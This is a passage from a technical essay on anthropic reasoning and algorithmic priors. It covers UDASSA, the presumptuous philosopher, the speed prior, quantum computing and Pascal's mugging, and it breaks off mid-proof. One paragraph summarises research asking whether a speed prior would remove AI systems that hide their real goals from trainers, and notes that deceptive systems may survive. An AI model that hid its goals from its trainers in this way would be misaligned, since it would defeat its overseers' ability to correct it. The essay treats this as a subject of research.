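Suppose two 200-bit programs generate worlds of different sizes. The smaller world has 1,000 observers, ten of whom have your data, and the larger has a million, 10,000 of whom do. With equal addresses, the weights of the matching observers sum to 1/100 in each world, so the two worlds are equally probable. Self-indication makes the larger world 1,000 times more probable. If the larger world also had only ten matching observers, equal addresses would make it 1,000 times less probable, and self-indication would make the two worlds equally probable. The equal-address rule therefore penalises a world for having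 observers whose data differ from yours, not for its total number of observers.

The equal-address rule is a case of what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, which says you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, meaning the observers you count yourself among. The formula n/N uses a reference class of all observers. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence that there are many observers. Gunter compares this to fishing, where you are more likely to catch something if the lake is full of fish. On this assumption, your existence multiplies a hypothesis's weight by N, and being one of the n matching observers multiplies it by n/N, so the combined factor is n.

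The two assumptions disagree about the doomsday argument, which *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, by Bostrom and Ćirković, illustrates with your birth rank. About 70 billion people were born before you. A random human has this rank with probability 1 in 200 billion if there will be 200 billion humans in total, and 1 in 200 trillion if there will be 200 trillion. Self-sampling therefore multiplies the odds of the short future against the long one by 1,000. Self-indication also multiplies the odds of the long future by 1,000, because it contains 1,000 times as many people, and the two factors cancel exactly.

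### Weighting observers by how easy they are to find

Universal addresses belong to the theory UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"). Dai originated it, and Finney (2005) stated it briefly in *UD + ASSA*. UDASSA applies the universal distribution, m, to a string x that encodes one moment of somebody's experience. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you treat your present moment as a random draw from all such moments, with probabilities given by m.

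In Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, most of the probability of a human experience comes from pairs of programs like Hutter's, one for the universe and one for the observer. Any such pair is a program that outputs your data, x. The combined weight of all the worlds that contain x is therefore at most a constant times m(x), no matter how many observers those worlds have.

Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented the theory in 2011, according to *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* applies a complexity prior directly to experiences, without first choosing a universe and then asking who you are in it. Like Leuenberger, he expects a description of physical laws plus directions to the brain to be shorter than a direct description of the brain's contents, though nobody has calculated either length. A commenter asked whether this was true of the mental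 state of Socrates, which may contain very little quantum mechanics.

In UDASSA, the number of copies of you matters because m adds up every program that prints x. If two copies are equally easy to find, two programs of the same length print your experience, so it has twice the weight it would have with one copy. Having n such copies has the same effect as making the program log2 n bits shorter, which is ten bits for 1,024 copies.

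The saving is limited when further copies are harder to find. Suppose a world is a row of numbered rooms with a copy of you in each, and an address is a room number in the self-delimiting code used for the neutrinos. Room 1 has a four-bit address, so its weight is 1/16. The other rooms together weigh at most another 1/16, even if the row is infinite. An infinite row is therefore at most twice as probable as a single room, given generators of equal length, whereas self-indication would give the infinite row an infinite advantage.

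Universal addresses also limit the doomsday argument. A program that specifies a total of 200 billion humans can store your rank as a fixed-length index of 38 bits. For 200 trillion humans the index takes 48 bits, so the short future is again favoured by a factor of about 1,000. But the self-delimiting code works for any number of humans and takes only 50 bits for your rank, so the short future can never gain more than 12 bits, or a factor of about 4,000, leaving out the fixed instructions. With equal addresses, it would be favoured over a future with 10^30 humans by a factor of 5 × 10^18.

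Christiano uses the theory to answer a puzzle about simulated minds. Suppose a computer two atoms thick runs a simulation of you and is then split lengthwise into two computers one atom thick. It is hard to identify the moment at which one mind becomes two. If finding the thick computer took 300 bits, finding either thin one might take 301, so their combined weight would be 2 × 2^-301 = 2^-300, the same as before. Nothing important happens at the split, but a thick computer has twice the weight of a thin one, although nobody inside could notice the thickness. The calculation assumes that these bits specify a region of space. If they instead gave the computer's place in a list of computers, thickness would be irrelevant and splitting would double the weight.

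### Objections to universal addresses

The choice of address language matters much more here than it did for comparing physical theories. With ten rooms in the row, the self-delimiting code gives room 1 a probability of 66%. A program that first counts the rooms can use a four-bit index for each, which gives every room a probability of 10%. Every universal machine can use both kinds of address, but the machine determines how many extra bits of instructions each kind needs, and a difference of a few bits decides which probabilities result. The invariance theorem limits the difference between machines to a constant, but that constant can easily exceed the few bits that matter when there are only ten rooms.

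As a partial defence, LessWrong's *UDASSA* argues that the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any other sampling assumption has a bound that depends only on the other assumption's complexity. This is another case of dominance. If c bits are enough to describe the fixed-length index, universal addresses give every observer at least 2^-c times the weight that equal addresses do. Someone who starts with a bad address language can therefore recover as evidence accumulates, but the bound is little help to someone in one of the ten rooms who gets no further evidence until the door opens.

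Even with an agreed language, some observers get more weight for reasons that seem irrelevant. A commenter on Christiano's post asked whether a program could locate someone by specifying the person nearest to an easily described landmark, such as a supermassive black hole. If so, that person would get more weight than someone with identical experiences in an ordinary place.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed UDASSA at length in 2021, uses bets to show what is odd about it. Suppose each copy in the ten rooms can bet a dollar at even odds that it is in room 1. Any copy that believes it has a 66% chance of being there accepts. One copy then wins a dollar and nine lose one, every time someone runs the experiment. Carlsmith also thinks we have almost no idea what a real observer's shortest address looks like, and warns that UDASSA's supporters may be guessing at addresses that give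 the answers they already wanted.

A defender can reply that some inequality is unavoidable. Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, points out that there is no uniform distribution over infinitely many separate observers. If each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if each had zero, the total would be zero. Some observers in an infinite world must therefore get more weight than others, and ease of description is at least a general rule for deciding which. This reply is convincing for infinite worlds, but it gives no reason to treat ten rooms unequally unless one insists on a single rule for finite and infinite cases.

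### The presumptuous philosopher

Nick Bostrom devised a thought experiment against the self-indication assumption. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two equally plausible candidates, T1 and T2. T2 implies a trillion times as many observers as T1. A simple experiment could decide between them, but a philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because the extra observers make T2 a trillion times more likely to be true.

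Bostrom and Ćirković use a trillion trillion observers for T1 and a trillion trillion trillion for T2. The philosopher's argument depends only on the ratio, so we can use 10^12 observers for T1 and 10^24 for T2 instead. The odds then depend on how many observers under each theory share your data.

| Observers with your data | Equal addresses | Universal addresses | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
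| One in a billion on each theory | even | roughly even, unless one theory puts matching observers in easier places | 10^12 to 1 for T2 |
| Exactly one on each theory | 10^12 to 1 for T1 | between even and about 10^12 to 1 for T1, if the place is no easier to find on T2 | even |

In the first row, T1 has 1,000 matching observers and T2 has 10^15. The equal-address sum is 10^-9 for both. With universal addresses, each theory's sum is at least 10^-9 times a constant, because a fixed-length index is one of the available addresses, and at most 1. T2 can therefore gain at most a factor of a billion, up to a constant factor, from having its matching observers in places with short addresses. Adding more observers to T2 doesn't change this limit.

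The second row reverses the roles. Someone who uses equal addresses now rejects T2 at odds of a trillion to one without doing the experiment, which is just as presumptuous. Universal addresses give the same result if your position is typical, because your index takes 40 bits on T1 and 80 bits on T2. If the same short description picks you out on both theories, such as "the first observer to form", the odds stay even.

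This case arises only if both theories guarantee exactly one person with your data. It is more natural to assume that each observer has some tiny probability p of having your data. T2 is then 10^12 times as likely to contain someone with your data. With equal addresses, this offsets T2's longer index and the odds are even again, so the equal-address rule penalises large universes less than the second row suggests.

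Bostrom and Ćirković consider the philosopher's conclusion close to a refutation of self-indication. The physicist Ken Olum accepts the conclusion if the priors are equal, but suggests they may not be, since a theory's prior probability might be inversely proportional to the size of the universe it proposes. A universe twice as big would then start with half the probability, and this penalty would cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion.

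This is an output penalty like those considered earlier. Bostrom and Ćirković reject it for much the same reasons as Yudkowsky and Wallace do, and add that, as stipulated in the story, there are good theoretical reasons for giving T1 and T2 similar priors.

Their better objection continues the story in 2200, when the remaining theories are T3 and T4. Both give the universe the same size, but observers are a trillion times denser under T4. A penalty on size treats the two theories alike, so self-indication again favours T4 by a trillion to one. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 that the experiment will support T4, and loses. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, so he still gives T4 odds of a million to one and accepts a second bet.

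To stop him, the penalty has to depend on the number of observers, N, instead of the volume of space. We then divide the prior by N, and self-indication multiplies the result by n, which gives n/N. Self-indication with a penalty of 1/N on the generator is therefore the same rule as equal addresses.

Defenders of self-indication can still argue that every alternative is worse. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that any other view must accept the doomsday argument as sound. Anyone who finds that argument's 1,000-fold shift towards early extinction as absurd as the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion will not regard the philosopher thought experiment as decisive against self-indication. Self-indication has a separate problem when the prior is universal.

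### Why the self-indication sum diverges

Multiplying by n is harmless if we consider only a few hypotheses, because we can divide by the total afterwards to get probabilities. With a universal prior we would need the total

Σ 2^-K(h) × n(h), summed over all worlds h,

and this is infinite. Infinite worlds make it infinite at once, since a program that repeats your surroundings forever has finite length and creates infinitely many copies of you. Gunter notes that self-indication makes us certain, given any positive prior, that there are infinitely many observers. But excluding infinite worlds does not help.

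Suppose that 200,000 bits, plus the bits that specify k, are enough for a program that generates a world with one copy of you and repeats it 2^(2^k) times. This is a reasonable order of magnitude, since Hutter estimated 160,000 bits for the laws of physics.

1. For k = 18, the self-delimiting code takes 12 bits, so the program has 200,012 bits.
2. It generates 2^(2^18) = 2^262,144 copies of you.
3. Its contribution to the sum is at least 2^-200,012 × 2^262,144 = 2^62,132.
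4. For k = 19, the program is no longer than before, but the contribution rises to at least 2^324,276.
5. Every larger k contributes even more, so the sum has infinitely many terms above 1 and cannot converge.

Each time k increases by one, the exponent in the number of copies doubles, but the program grows only by the few bits needed to write k.

No computable penalty for length fixes this, however steep it is. Let g(l) be any computable weight for programs of l bits that falls as l grows. Some program contains k, calculates 1/g(k), and generates at least that many copies of you. For large k, this program is shorter than k bits, because its length is a constant plus the length of k in the self-delimiting code. Its weight is therefore at least g(k), and its contribution, which is its weight times the number of copies, is at least 1. So the largest number of observers that a program of l bits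 can generate grows faster than any computable function of l, and for every computable penalty there are short programs that generate enough observers to outweigh it.

We could try considering only programs of up to L bits and letting L grow. For any given L, the sum over finite worlds is finite, but as L grows, worlds with vastly more observers keep coming to dominate it. All these worlds contain your exact data, so your data can't rule any of them out. Predictions also fail because some programs show all their copies a 1 next and others show them a 0, both groups have infinite total weight, and infinity divided by infinity does not give a probability. Dai reached a similar conclusion in 1998, writing that the rule "can be discarded immediately" because worlds with very many observers and high universal priors would dominate.

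### Repairs

Equal addresses make the sum converge, because n/N is never more than 1 and the weights 2^-K(h) add up to at most 1. Olum's penalty on spatial size would not guarantee convergence, since a computable world can pack any number of observers into a given volume. But n/N has no definite value if both numbers are infinite, because the fraction depends on the order in which we list the observers. It tends to one half if matching and non-matching observers alternate, and to one third if two non-matching observers follow each matching one.

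In another message of April 1999, Dai told Bostrom that he saw two ways to make such fractions converge. Either the universe repeats itself in every direction in which it is infinite, or the calculation includes a decreasing factor. The universe may not repeat itself this way, and a decreasing factor gives some observers more weight than others, as universal addresses do.

A different proposal uses time as the natural order. Mallah (1998), in *Re: hypotheses of everything; measure*, suggested running all the programs at the same speed and comparing how many conscious computations each has produced as time goes to infinity. Dai objected that the result would depend heavily on the computer. A quantum computer and a Turing machine, for example, could give very different answers. This is worse than the usual dependence on the choice of computer, because the invariance theorem limits differences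 in program length but not in speed.

Universal addresses work for every computable world, finite or infinite, because the address weights within each world add up to at most 1. No other rule of the three works with a universal prior unless the worlds are restricted. However, universal addresses make your probability of being a particular observer depend on an arbitrary choice of machine.

One could instead stop weighting observers. *Reducing Suffering's Anthropics without Reference Classes* recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once and using ordinary priors to choose between hypotheses. A world then gets its full weight 2^-K(h) if it contains your data anywhere. The sum of these weights converges, but with no penalty for the address of your data, the program that counts through the binary numbers keeps its full weight whatever you observe.

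Dai himself abandoned UDASSA. Dai's *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* reprints his reasons from 2007, which begin with a game. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and he supports your family financially if you are right. If you count observers equally across the possible outcomes, 91 of the 100 exist in the outcome where the die lands on 0, so you should be 91% confident that it did. But Dai would answer "no", because that answer helps the family in nine outcomes out of ten.

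A commenter replied that universal addresses needn't give a 91% probability of a 0. If each copy takes about 6.5 extra bits to find, the 91 copies together weigh about as much as one, and the probability returns to 10%. Another pointed out that the family gets paid once per outcome rather than once per copy, so "no" can be the right answer even for someone who is 91% confident of a 0. The game therefore doesn't refute UDASSA, but it does show a difference between the probability of being a certain observer and the weight that should guide a choice.

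Dai's other reasons were that no universal machine is privileged and that a universal prior gives no weight to uncomputable worlds, which might exist. He concluded that the weights are best understood as how much you care about what happens in each world. On this view, the weights can differ from person to person, and nobody has to decide which observer they are. However, someone who cares about a world in proportion to its population will get the same divergent sum when they calculate expected utility.

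## Charging for computation

None of the penalties so far accounts for how long a program runs. Under m and M, the weight of the program that lists all 100-bit strings depends only on its 40 bits of code, although it needs more than 10^32 steps to write the list. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, introduced in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), makes data less probable the longer they take to compute. He argues that whoever computes our universe probably has limited resources and would choose the fastest method, so we should expect our universe to be quick to compute. In *Speed Prior*, a lecture published by Serious Science, he compares this to the files on a computer, most of which take microseconds to produce, while a few take hours and very few take days.

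### A fast way to compute everything

The listing program is a slow way to compute everything. If it writes all strings in order of length, it must write more than 10^32 symbols before reaching the string of one hundred 1s, but a short loop could print that string in a few hundred steps.

Schmidhuber's procedure FAST, which he adapted from a search algorithm by Levin, runs all programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i-l(p)) steps, where l(p) is the length of p in bits, writes down the outputs, and then starts again with phase i + 1. In phase 10, for instance, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, an 8-bit program gets four, and a 10-bit program gets one. In phase 11, each gets twice as many. By Kraft's inequality, the programs in phase i take at most 2^i steps in total, so repeating the earlier phases only about doubles the work.

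A program of l bits that needs t steps to print x first succeeds when 2^(i-l) is at least t, which means that i is at least l + log2 t. The smallest value of this sum is the Levin complexity of x:

Kt(x) = min {l(p) + log2 t(p, x)}, over all programs p that print x.

FAST prints x in phase Kt(x), rounded up. If a 30-bit loop prints one hundred 1s in 200 steps, the string's Kt is at most 38, and FAST prints it in fewer than 10^12 steps.

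FAST also improves on Schmidhuber's 1997 schedule, which gave program number k one step in every 2^k. A 20-bit program may be the millionth on the list, in which case the old schedule would slow it down by a factor of 2^1,000,000, compared with about 2^21 under FAST.

### From phases to probabilities

Schmidhuber postulates that everything FAST cannot compute within time t should have a total prior probability inversely proportional to t. Since each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, he gives phase i the weight 2^-i:

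S(x) = Σ 2^-i S_i(x), summed over all phases i,

where S_i(x) is the sum of 2^-l(p) over the programs whose output begins with x in phase i. If FAST has not printed x by the end of phase k, x can gain probability only from later phases. Their weights add up to 2^-k, as the postulate requires.

The same reasoning bounds S(x) from above. No program prints x before phase Kt(x), and from then on S_i(x) is at most 1, so S(x) is at most 2 × 2^-Kt(x). Schmidhuber states the bound as S(x) ≤ 2^-Kt(x), omitting the factor of 2, but nothing important depends on that factor.

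For most strings, S(x) is far below this bound. A program that first prints x in phase i contributes 2^-l in that phase and in every later one, for a total of 2^-l × 2^-(i-1), or about 2^-2l/t. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves that S(x) equals the sum of these terms up to a constant factor. Length therefore counts twice, because longer programs get fewer steps in each phase and coin flips are less likely to produce them.

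They propose a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^-l(p) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

Like S, this prior gives a total probability of at most 1/t to everything that no program can compute within t steps. Under both priors, if some program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in f(n) steps, then programs that take much longer than f(n) contribute a vanishing share of the probability as n grows.

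### Time budgets as exclusive alternatives

One step of a computation does not exclude another, so Yudkowsky's argument that only exclusive alternatives divide probability seems to rule out a penalty for time. Schmidhuber's algorithm GUESS answers this by choosing a time budget at random:

1. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set the budget to 2^i steps.
2. Run the universal machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to choose the bit and halve the budget.
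3. Stop when the number of steps taken exceeds the budget.

S(x) is, up to a constant factor, the probability that the output begins with x. A program of l bits that needs t steps finishes only if the initial budget was at least 2^l × t, which has probability about 2^-l/t. The coin also has to produce the program's l bits, so the total probability is about 2^-2l/t. If the budget is not halved for each program bit, we get S_Kt, again up to a constant factor.

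A budget of eight steps excludes a budget of 16, so these alternatives divide the probability between them, but this does not settle how steep the penalty should be. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes the speed prior as a monkey that types a maximum running time in a self-delimiting code and then types the program. In GUESS, this code is a row of tails that ends in heads, so a budget of 10^120 steps takes about 399 tosses. With the number code used for the neutrinos, the monkey could type 10 in 11 bits and 120 in 14 bits, then add an instruction to raise 10 to the power of 120. Budgets would still exclude each other, but some extremely slow programs would lose very little weight.

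The penalty would also change to 1/t^2 if the coin were biased so that each further doubling of the budget had a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2. The rate of 1/t therefore comes from Schmidhuber's postulate, and his argument from limited resources supports it only loosely. As he notes, the expected running time of GUESS is infinite, because each possible number of tosses i adds 2^-i × 2^i = 1 to the average budget.

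### How far this is a penalty on output

Writing N bits takes at least N steps, so Kt includes at least log2 N bits for running time. This resembles dividing a program's weight by its output count, which also adds a penalty of log2 N bits. The table applies the three priors to the 100-bit strings, assuming that printing one string directly takes about 200 steps and leaving out fixed instructions.

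| What the program does | Program length | Time, log2 t | Total under S_Kt | Total under S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all 100-bit strings | 40 | at least 107 | 147 | 187 |
| Prints one typical string directly | 115 | 8 | 123 | 238 |
| Counts through the list to a typical string and prints only that | 140 | about 100 | 240 | 380 |

Under S_Kt, the program that prints one string is now 2^24 times as probable as the program that lists them all. Under Schmidhuber's own prior, the program that lists them all is still 2^51 times as probable as the one that prints a single string, because this prior counts the single-string program's extra 75 bits twice. So whether a speed prior reverses the original comparison depends on which version we use.

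The third row includes penalties for both length and time. A program that counts through a list to item i usually needs about log2 i bits for the address, and its running time adds at least log2 i more. Under S the address bits count twice, so the total is about three times log2 i. When only length is penalised, listing the strings and selecting one is the same explanation as printing it, up to a constant, but under S_Kt the two explanations differ by 117 bits.

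Some items avoid the penalty for a long address but not the penalty for a long running time. The string of one hundred 1s is the last on the list, so "take the last item" is a short address for it, but a program that counts its way there still takes 2^100 steps. A program that can jump to the right place avoids most of the running-time penalty, and this list allows that because each string is its own position. The running-time penalty therefore depends on the work a program does, and on the size of the list only if the program has to go through it.

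The same penalty affects the theory that all universes exist. Hutter showed that a program for all universes, together with directions to ours, is only a constant longer than an ordinary theory. But if the directions can be used only after FAST produces our universe, FAST takes about 2^(l+1) times as long to produce it as our universe's own program would, where l is that program's length. If l is 160,000 bits, as Hutter guessed, this adds about 160,000 bits to the time penalty, so the two theories are no longer nearly tied.

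A speed prior also penalises infinite outputs less than division by N(p), which gives them zero weight from the start. The time t(p, x) covers only the printing of the data observed so far, so after n zeros, a program that prints zeros forever still has a weight proportional to about 1/n, and it still predicts another zero. The probability of seeing 2n zeros is about half the probability of seeing n, with the other half assigned to outputs that stop, so only an output that never ends has probability zero.

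Running time also limits memory, because filling s cells takes at least s steps. Neither prior penalises memory separately, though some agent designs do.

### How well speed priors predict

Speed priors lack dominance because the fraction of a hypothesis's probability that they guarantee shrinks as the hypothesis takes longer to run. Filan and colleagues show that this does little harm when the data are easy to compute.

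Suppose a 200-bit program prints a sequence and takes n^3 steps to print the first n bits. Under S_Kt, the first million bits have a probability of at least 2^-260, since 10^18 steps add about 60 bits. The bound that Filan and colleagues use then allows at most about 360 wrong predictions among them. If the program instead took 2^n steps, each prediction would add one bit to the time penalty, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

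Their main theorem covers random data as well. It requires a source whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. If L is the expected loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, the additional loss from using S_Kt is at most

2D + 2√(L × D),

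where D grows no faster than log n. Over n predictions this is at most of the order of √(n log n), so the additional loss per prediction tends to zero. A method that Vovk published in 1989 requires the user to fix a time limit in advance, such as n^3, and fails on sources that need more. S_Kt does not need such a limit.

Filan and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for Schmidhuber's S only for deterministic sequences. Each random bit divides the weight of a program that contains it by four instead of two, so their proof gives no useful limit when the data are random. They suspect that S does not satisfy the stronger theorem, but leave the question open.

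We can calculate S and S_Kt to any desired accuracy, which we cannot do with M or by dividing by N(p). Programs that have not printed x after t steps can together add at most about 1/t to the probability of x, so we can stop once that bound is small enough.

| | S | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approximate the prior, any string of n bits | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
| The same for sequences that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
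| Proven additional loss, deterministic polynomial-time data | order of log n | order of log n |
| Proven additional loss, random polynomial-time data | no useful bound | order of √(n log n) |

S is faster to compute than S_Kt because it counts program length twice. After k phases of FAST, the programs still missing can add at most 2^-k to S(x). They might add as much as 2/(k + 1) to S_Kt(x), because FAST has not yet tried programs longer than k bits and some of those may be quick. Counting length twice also weakens S's guarantee for random data.

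Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation that works for all strings. If one existed, we could compute a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the bit that the approximation makes less probable. The same construction defeats any computable prior. The loss bounds would allow only about log n errors on this sequence, but a predictor using the approximation would be wrong at every step. *logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* finds a similar limit for predictors that take about 2^n steps. For any predictor that uses a fixed multiple of 2^n steps, another with a larger multiple can calculate some bits that the first can only guess.

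Researchers have since considered speed priors for training AI systems. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses the claim that a steep time penalty might eliminate systems that hide their real goals, because they must do extra computation to model the goal their trainers intended. The rebuttal is that when tasks are varied enough, speed and simplicity both favour systems that have learned how to learn, and these may still be deceptive.

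### Random events and the age of the universe

Schmidhuber derives several predictions about physics from the speed prior. The first is that apparently random outcomes, such as when a neutron decays, come from a short and fast pseudo-random generator, a program whose output only looks random. He expects the same of measurements on entangled particles, which may show regularities that connect distant events.

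This prediction follows partly from his assumption that a deterministic program computes the universe, and partly from counting length twice. Suppose that a 20-bit instruction copies n random bits to the output. Under S, its contributions to all 2^n possible strings add up to about 2^-(40+n)/t. A 300-bit pseudo-random generator that runs equally fast contributes 2^-600/t, so once n exceeds 560, the generator is more probable than true randomness before we look at any data. Under S_Kt the totals are 2^-20/t and 2^-300/t, and their ratio does not depend on n, so a penalty on time alone gives no reason to expect that physics is pseudo-random.

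Evidence against the prediction would be hard to find. The second billion binary digits of π look random although a short program computes them, and Schmidhuber notes that a simple pattern is much harder to recognise when most of its values are missing. He blames the lack of supporting evidence on how few people have looked for it. However, the speed prior provides only limited reason to search for long. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic* calls it the most "conservative" of the three priors it compares, because under the speed prior the best compression found so far is essentially final.

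He also predicts that the universe will not become many times older than it is now. The probability that it reaches 2^n times its present age is at most 2^-n, so its chance of becoming ten times as old is at most about 10%. This is the same halving as with the row of zeros, but here he treats the missing probability as a real chance that the sequence ends. The figures assume that each period of the universe's history takes equally long to compute. If the total computation grew with the cube of the universe's age, the chance of doubling that age would be one in eight. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the limit would not apply if the early states were much harder to compute than the later ones.

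Jansson and Tallant regarded an argument that the universe will end early as a reason not to count everything in it. Schmidhuber accepts that the universe will end early, but this conclusion depends on the 1/t postulate, and no observation can test the conclusion soon.

### Quantum physics and quantum computers

The time penalty for a very long history is small. Suppose an ordinary computer needs 10^120 steps to calculate the history of the visible universe. That running time adds about 399 bits to Kt, which is little compared with Hutter's guess of 160,000 bits for the laws of physics. If the number of steps were a hundred times larger, the penalty would grow by about seven bits.

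Entanglement can add a far larger penalty. A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, and describing n entangled qubits in general takes 2^n amplitudes. A direct classical simulation must update all of them, which takes at least about 2^n steps and adds n bits to Kt. About 400 qubits therefore carry the same penalty as the 10^120-step history. If 10^80 particles were entangled in a way that allowed no shortcut, the penalty would be around 10^80 bits. A speed prior on a classical machine would then give almost any theory in which physics only approximates the full wave function more weight than the exact theory.

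This penalty applies to computing the wave function, not to the number of worlds. A collapse theory has to calculate the same amplitudes until collapse, so it saves time only if collapses prevent large entangled states from forming. The argument also assumes that no classical method can simulate such states quickly. Some entangled states can be simulated quickly, and nobody has proved that quantum computers in general have no efficient classical simulation.

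In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber predicted that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", because it would require exponentially growing resources. In the Serious Science lecture, he concedes that two kinds of machine may work: those that simulate quantum systems, and adiabatic machines, which solve a problem by slowly changing a quantum system. He still expects general-purpose machines that could break cryptographic codes to fail.

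Quantum computers have improved considerably since then. IT-Online's *Researchers achieve quantum advantage* (2026) reports that IBM and the University of Chicago ran a circuit on 70 logical qubits, each encoded across several physical qubits so that the machine can detect errors. The circuit had 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 operations of another type, and ran in about 15 minutes. According to the team, many leading classical methods would take too long to be practical, and a statistical test sets a lower limit on how accurately the machine ran the circuit.

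Error rates have also fallen. Quantinuum (2026) announced in October that its Helios machine had stored a logical qubit with about five errors per million rounds of error checking. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives 772 per million for Google's earlier Willow chip. Errors on Helios fell by an average factor of 12 with each increase in the size of the error-correcting code, the kind of exponential improvement a large machine would need.

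Storing a qubit is easier than computing with it. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports about seven errors per 100,000 for a simple operation between two logical qubits. Helios has 98 physical qubits, whereas known useful applications would need around 100 logical qubits. Quantinuum expects that by 2029 it will have a general-purpose machine that corrects its own errors.

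These results count against general pessimism about quantum computers, but they do not yet contradict the speed prior. Simulating the IBM circuit directly would take about 2^70 × 2,883, or 3.4 × 10^24, steps, which is negligible if simulating the universe already takes 10^120. A clear conflict would begin at roughly 400 logical qubits, if they ran a computation with no classical shortcut and we could check the answer. A thousand such qubits would add about 600 bits to the penalty for our universe. If they worked, they would refute any theory that avoids these extra steps by having large quantum computations fail.

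The speed prior could survive even that result if we changed the reference machine. *Efficient Induction* considers a prior over hypotheses that small classical circuits can compute, concludes that this prior is almost certainly wrong because real probabilities are quantum, and proposes using quantum circuits instead. On a quantum reference machine, the IBM circuit's 2,883 operations would add about 12 bits for time, compared with 82 for the direct classical simulation. The invariance theorem does not limit this difference in speed. Whether a time penalty disfavours a quantum universe therefore depends on whether the reference machine is classical or quantum.

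## Charging for the number of people a choice affects

A penalty on running time also seems to solve a problem with maximising expected utility. An agent that does this multiplies each outcome's utility (a number for how good it is) by its probability and adds up the results. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, observed that utility can grow far faster than prior probability shrinks, because a short program can simulate an enormous number of people. He considered penalising programs for time and memory, which he called "a hack that solves the problem", but he doubted that it was true. Such a penalty would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less memory to compute.

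Schmidhuber's penalty of 1/t is also slightly too weak to keep the expected number of people finite. If a program simulates new people forever at a steady rate, then each time its running time doubles, the number of people doubles and the probability halves. Every doubling therefore adds the same amount to the expected number, so the total is infinite. A penalty of 1/t^2 would make it finite, but would also make the painted backdrop even more probable.

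### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a good reason to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's finite version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers, in which each additional arrow repeats the previous operation:

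- 3↑3 = 3^3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of powers that is 7,625,597,484,987 threes high
- 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3). To reach it, start with 3, replace it with a tower of that many threes, replace the result with a tower of *that* many threes, and continue for about 3↑↑↑3 rounds.

A program for any of these numbers needs a short loop and the number of arrows. In the self-delimiting code used for the neutrinos, three arrows take 7 bits, while four or five take 8, so adding a fourth arrow only halves the prior and adding a fifth leaves it unchanged.

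The rest of the stranger's story takes many more bits, because a program has to specify the outer universe and the stranger's place in it. But the extra bits make no practical difference. If the story takes 200,000 bits, we multiply the stakes by 2^-200,000, which lowers the exponent of 3 by about 126,000. Even for 3↑↑↑3, that exponent is a tower of more than seven trillion threes.

Ordinary large numbers don't cause this trouble. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite" and leaves with Pascal's wallet. According to Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), this mugger offers a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness, and we can reasonably give him less than one chance in a quintillion of telling the truth. A googol (10^100) of lives doesn't cause trouble either if the story takes well over 332 bits. But the story would need about 3 × 10^100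 bits to offset a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol).

The stranger might instead kill everyone if he *does* get the money, but Yudkowsky argues that this possibility would cancel out the threatened one only if the two balanced almost perfectly. The stranger's words are probably at least slightly better evidence for one than for the other, and with stakes this high, even a tiny difference in probability determines the decision.

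### De Blanc's theorems

The mugger is not essential to the problem. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent that can enter a number k into an unknown function and receive another number, whose utility matters to the agent. The agent has already tried finitely many other inputs. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

- Every computable function that fits the known results has a positive probability.
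- Some computable function gives a positive lower limit on these probabilities. The prior itself need not be computable, so universal priors qualify.
- Some unbounded computable function gives a lower limit on the size of the utilities, ignoring their sign.

The expected utility of entering k then does not converge. The proof finds infinitely many hypotheses that each contribute at least 1 to the size of the sum:

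1. Put all programs in a list, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs for input k. No computable function can stay above B. If F did, we could write a program that finds its own position n in the list and outputs F(n), and then B(n) would be at least F(n).
2. Take the program that outputs B(j). Turn it into a hypothesis that repeats the known results for the inputs already tried, but for k returns a number whose utility has a size of at least B(j).
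3. This conversion is mechanical, so we can compute a limit q(j) such that every hypothesis built this way from the first j programs has a probability of at least 1/q(j).
4. Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each of these, probability times utility has a size of at least 1.

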